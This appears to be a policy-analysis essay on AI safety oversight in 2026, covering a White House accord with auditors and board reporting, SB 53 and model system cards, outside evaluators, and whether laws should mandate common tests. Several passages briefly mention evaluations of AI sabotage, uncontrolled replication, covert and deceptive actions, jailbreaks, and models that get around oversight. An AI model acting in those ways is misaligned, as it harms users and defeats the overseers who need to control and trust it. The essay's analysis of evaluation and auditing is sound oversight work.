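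The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is about controls more than measurement. It has four layers, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to computer systems.
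2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and other controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

None of the four layers commits a company to publish test results or the auditor's findings. The signatories wrote that the controls would give the public confidence, but under the accord, the reports go to the board.

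The companies later agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three commitments for December 31, 2026: forming an internal safety team, hiring an external auditor, and announcing a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. They have promised to announce only the roadmap, which covers future controls rather than test scores.

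The auditors don't have to finish by any particular date, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and have no audit results for another year. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

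The accord also does not say what qualifies someone to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from an accreditation rule, but the question matters because two auditors with different standards could report very differently on the same model's controls.

A separate order from June 2026 lets the federal government examine advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday. Developers can choose whether to take part. In a letter to Trump on September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates called the process confidential and urged the administration to publish the framework behind it. So officials may learn more about a model without the public finding out what they learned or how they tested it.

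Congress has passed no equivalent of the state laws. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would establish standards, metrics and evaluation tools for AI. Its first title deals with voluntary measures, so it would give developers better ways to measure their models but might not require them to report the results.

### Did OpenAI's reports change after SB 53?

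OpenAI's system cards show little sign that SB 53 added new subjects to the company's reporting. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about five months before the law took effect, and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about eight months after. The GPT-5 card already covered what the law now requires large developers to summarise.

| Subject in SB 53 | GPT-5 card, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 |
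|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk assessments | Tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Tests under the same framework |
| Results | Treated as "High" capability in biology and chemistry | "Critical" capability in cybersecurity |
| Outside evaluators | METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, among others | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute |

The newer card has a long chapter on monitoring the model. SB 53 may have encouraged this a little, because it requires large developers' frameworks to address models that get around oversight during internal use. But OpenAI had a good reason to cover the subject even without the law, because Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

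The California law is unlikely to have a large effect on OpenAI's reporting, since OpenAI already published long system cards. The California legislature acknowledged that major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily and said it wanted reporting to be consistent across the industry. For a developer like OpenAI, the law mainly makes it harder to stop reporting or to publish late.

xAI had more room to change. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation, and xAI released it in August 2026, after SB 53 took effect. The Commission's power to fine developers began the same month, and the company had also been getting bad grades for safety from outside groups. The timing is consistent with an effect from either law but doesn't show which of these pressures mattered, if any.

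A better comparison would cover the reports' details as well as their headings. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM reporting standard. It found that each included some useful details that the others lacked. Scoring the same developers' 2026 reports on the same criteria would show whether they had become more complete. Reporting might have improved everywhere, so developers the law doesn't cover would make a useful control group.

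### Do outside evaluators widen what gets measured?

When outside evaluators work with a developer's cooperation, they mostly go deeper into risks that the developer already tests for. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the subjects that several of them had covered:

| Evaluator | Subjects |
|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological risks |
| Pattern Labs | Network attacks, evasion and software vulnerabilities |
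| METR | Automated AI research, uncontrolled replication and sabotage |
| Apollo Research | Covert and deceptive actions |
| FAR.AI | Jailbreaks, including for biological misuse |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and safeguards |

The subjects that evaluators examine closely resemble those in developers' own safety frameworks, because developers invite evaluators to help with decisions under those frameworks. The evaluators can still measure something new. For example, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which nobody could have learned from a standard benchmark.

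Independent researchers measure a wider range of properties when they don't need the developer's permission. For example, they have published hundreds of evaluations of bias and unequal performance, which developers report little about.

Developers also influence how outsiders test their models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers lessons and recommendations for designing valid tests of frontier models, and notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. This advice could prevent mistakes, since a test with too few tools can make an agent look much weaker than it is. It also gives OpenAI a say in what counts as a good test of its own models.

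More outside testing will do little good if developers ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public evidence that developers respond to such results. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

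They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. Only 25 of the 179 (14%) had a specific and proportionate company response on the public record, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The researchers found some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but binding action in only one case.

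Developers may have responded to some of the other 154 findings. A response counted only if the developer documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding, so a developer that fixed a problem quietly, or was already working on it, would look the same as one that did nothing. The 86% is therefore the share of findings without a publicly visible adequate response, and the share that developers ignored is probably lower.

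The researchers used developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what might be a credible hazard, which also limited the range of subjects. A serious finding about hiring bias or privacy could easily fall outside the 211 findings selected, even if an evaluator had documented it well. The study is therefore better evidence of whether companies respond to risks they have already recognised than of whether outsiders can make them recognise new ones.

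Major developers have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings asks how to make sure the results are useful (*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). An evaluator with access might still use a weak test, run out of time, or be unable to publish an important finding, as happened with much of the evidence behind METR's estimate for Anthropic.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for more demanding checks because outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. It notes that financial statements, food and consumer products face stricter scrutiny. Casper and colleagues compare AI with some of the same industries and recommend formal procedures for access, response, verification and follow-up. A simple version would require a developer to reply publicly to each serious finding within a fixed time, even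 if only to explain why it disagreed. Evaluators would then know which of their results had made a difference, though the range of tests would not widen.

### Should the law name the tests?

The main argument for requiring common tests is that a few shared results are more useful than many scattered ones. The five responsible-AI results in Stanford HAI's table let readers compare at most one pair of models. If all seven developers had run the same test, their seven results would have let readers compare all 21 pairs. A requirement would also give developers less freedom to publish only the tests that suited them.

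Governments could avoid some weaknesses of public benchmarks by running the tests themselves. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which NIST tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle images and text. Hidden questions make it much harder for developers to train on the answers, and a single tester can use the same evaluation setup for every model.

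A statute is a bad place to name a benchmark, because the benchmark can become outdated before the law takes effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. If legislators had required a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified would have been an obvious choice. Developers would then have been legally required from January 2027 to report results on a test that OpenAI, its main sponsor, had abandoned in February 2026 and advised everyone else to drop.

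Compulsory tests also give developers a reason to train for them. A developer that had to publish a jailbreak score might train against the kinds of jailbreak tested and neglect others.

These are good objections to a permanent list of tests, but weaker objections to letting an agency choose a few common tests and replace them when they stop being useful. New York's rulemaking power might be broad enough to allow this. Developers could still run any other tests they thought necessary. For dangerous capabilities, where the best tests are new and partly secret, it makes more sense to let developers choose the tests and require them to list every one they ran.

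Jailbreak resistance would be a reasonable first subject for common tests, because an agency could keep writing new attacks. The agency would have to fix the number of attempts and test each product with its usual safeguards on. It would also have to publish the scores, because otherwise only officials could use them to compare models, and everyone else would still have to rely on the results developers choose to report.
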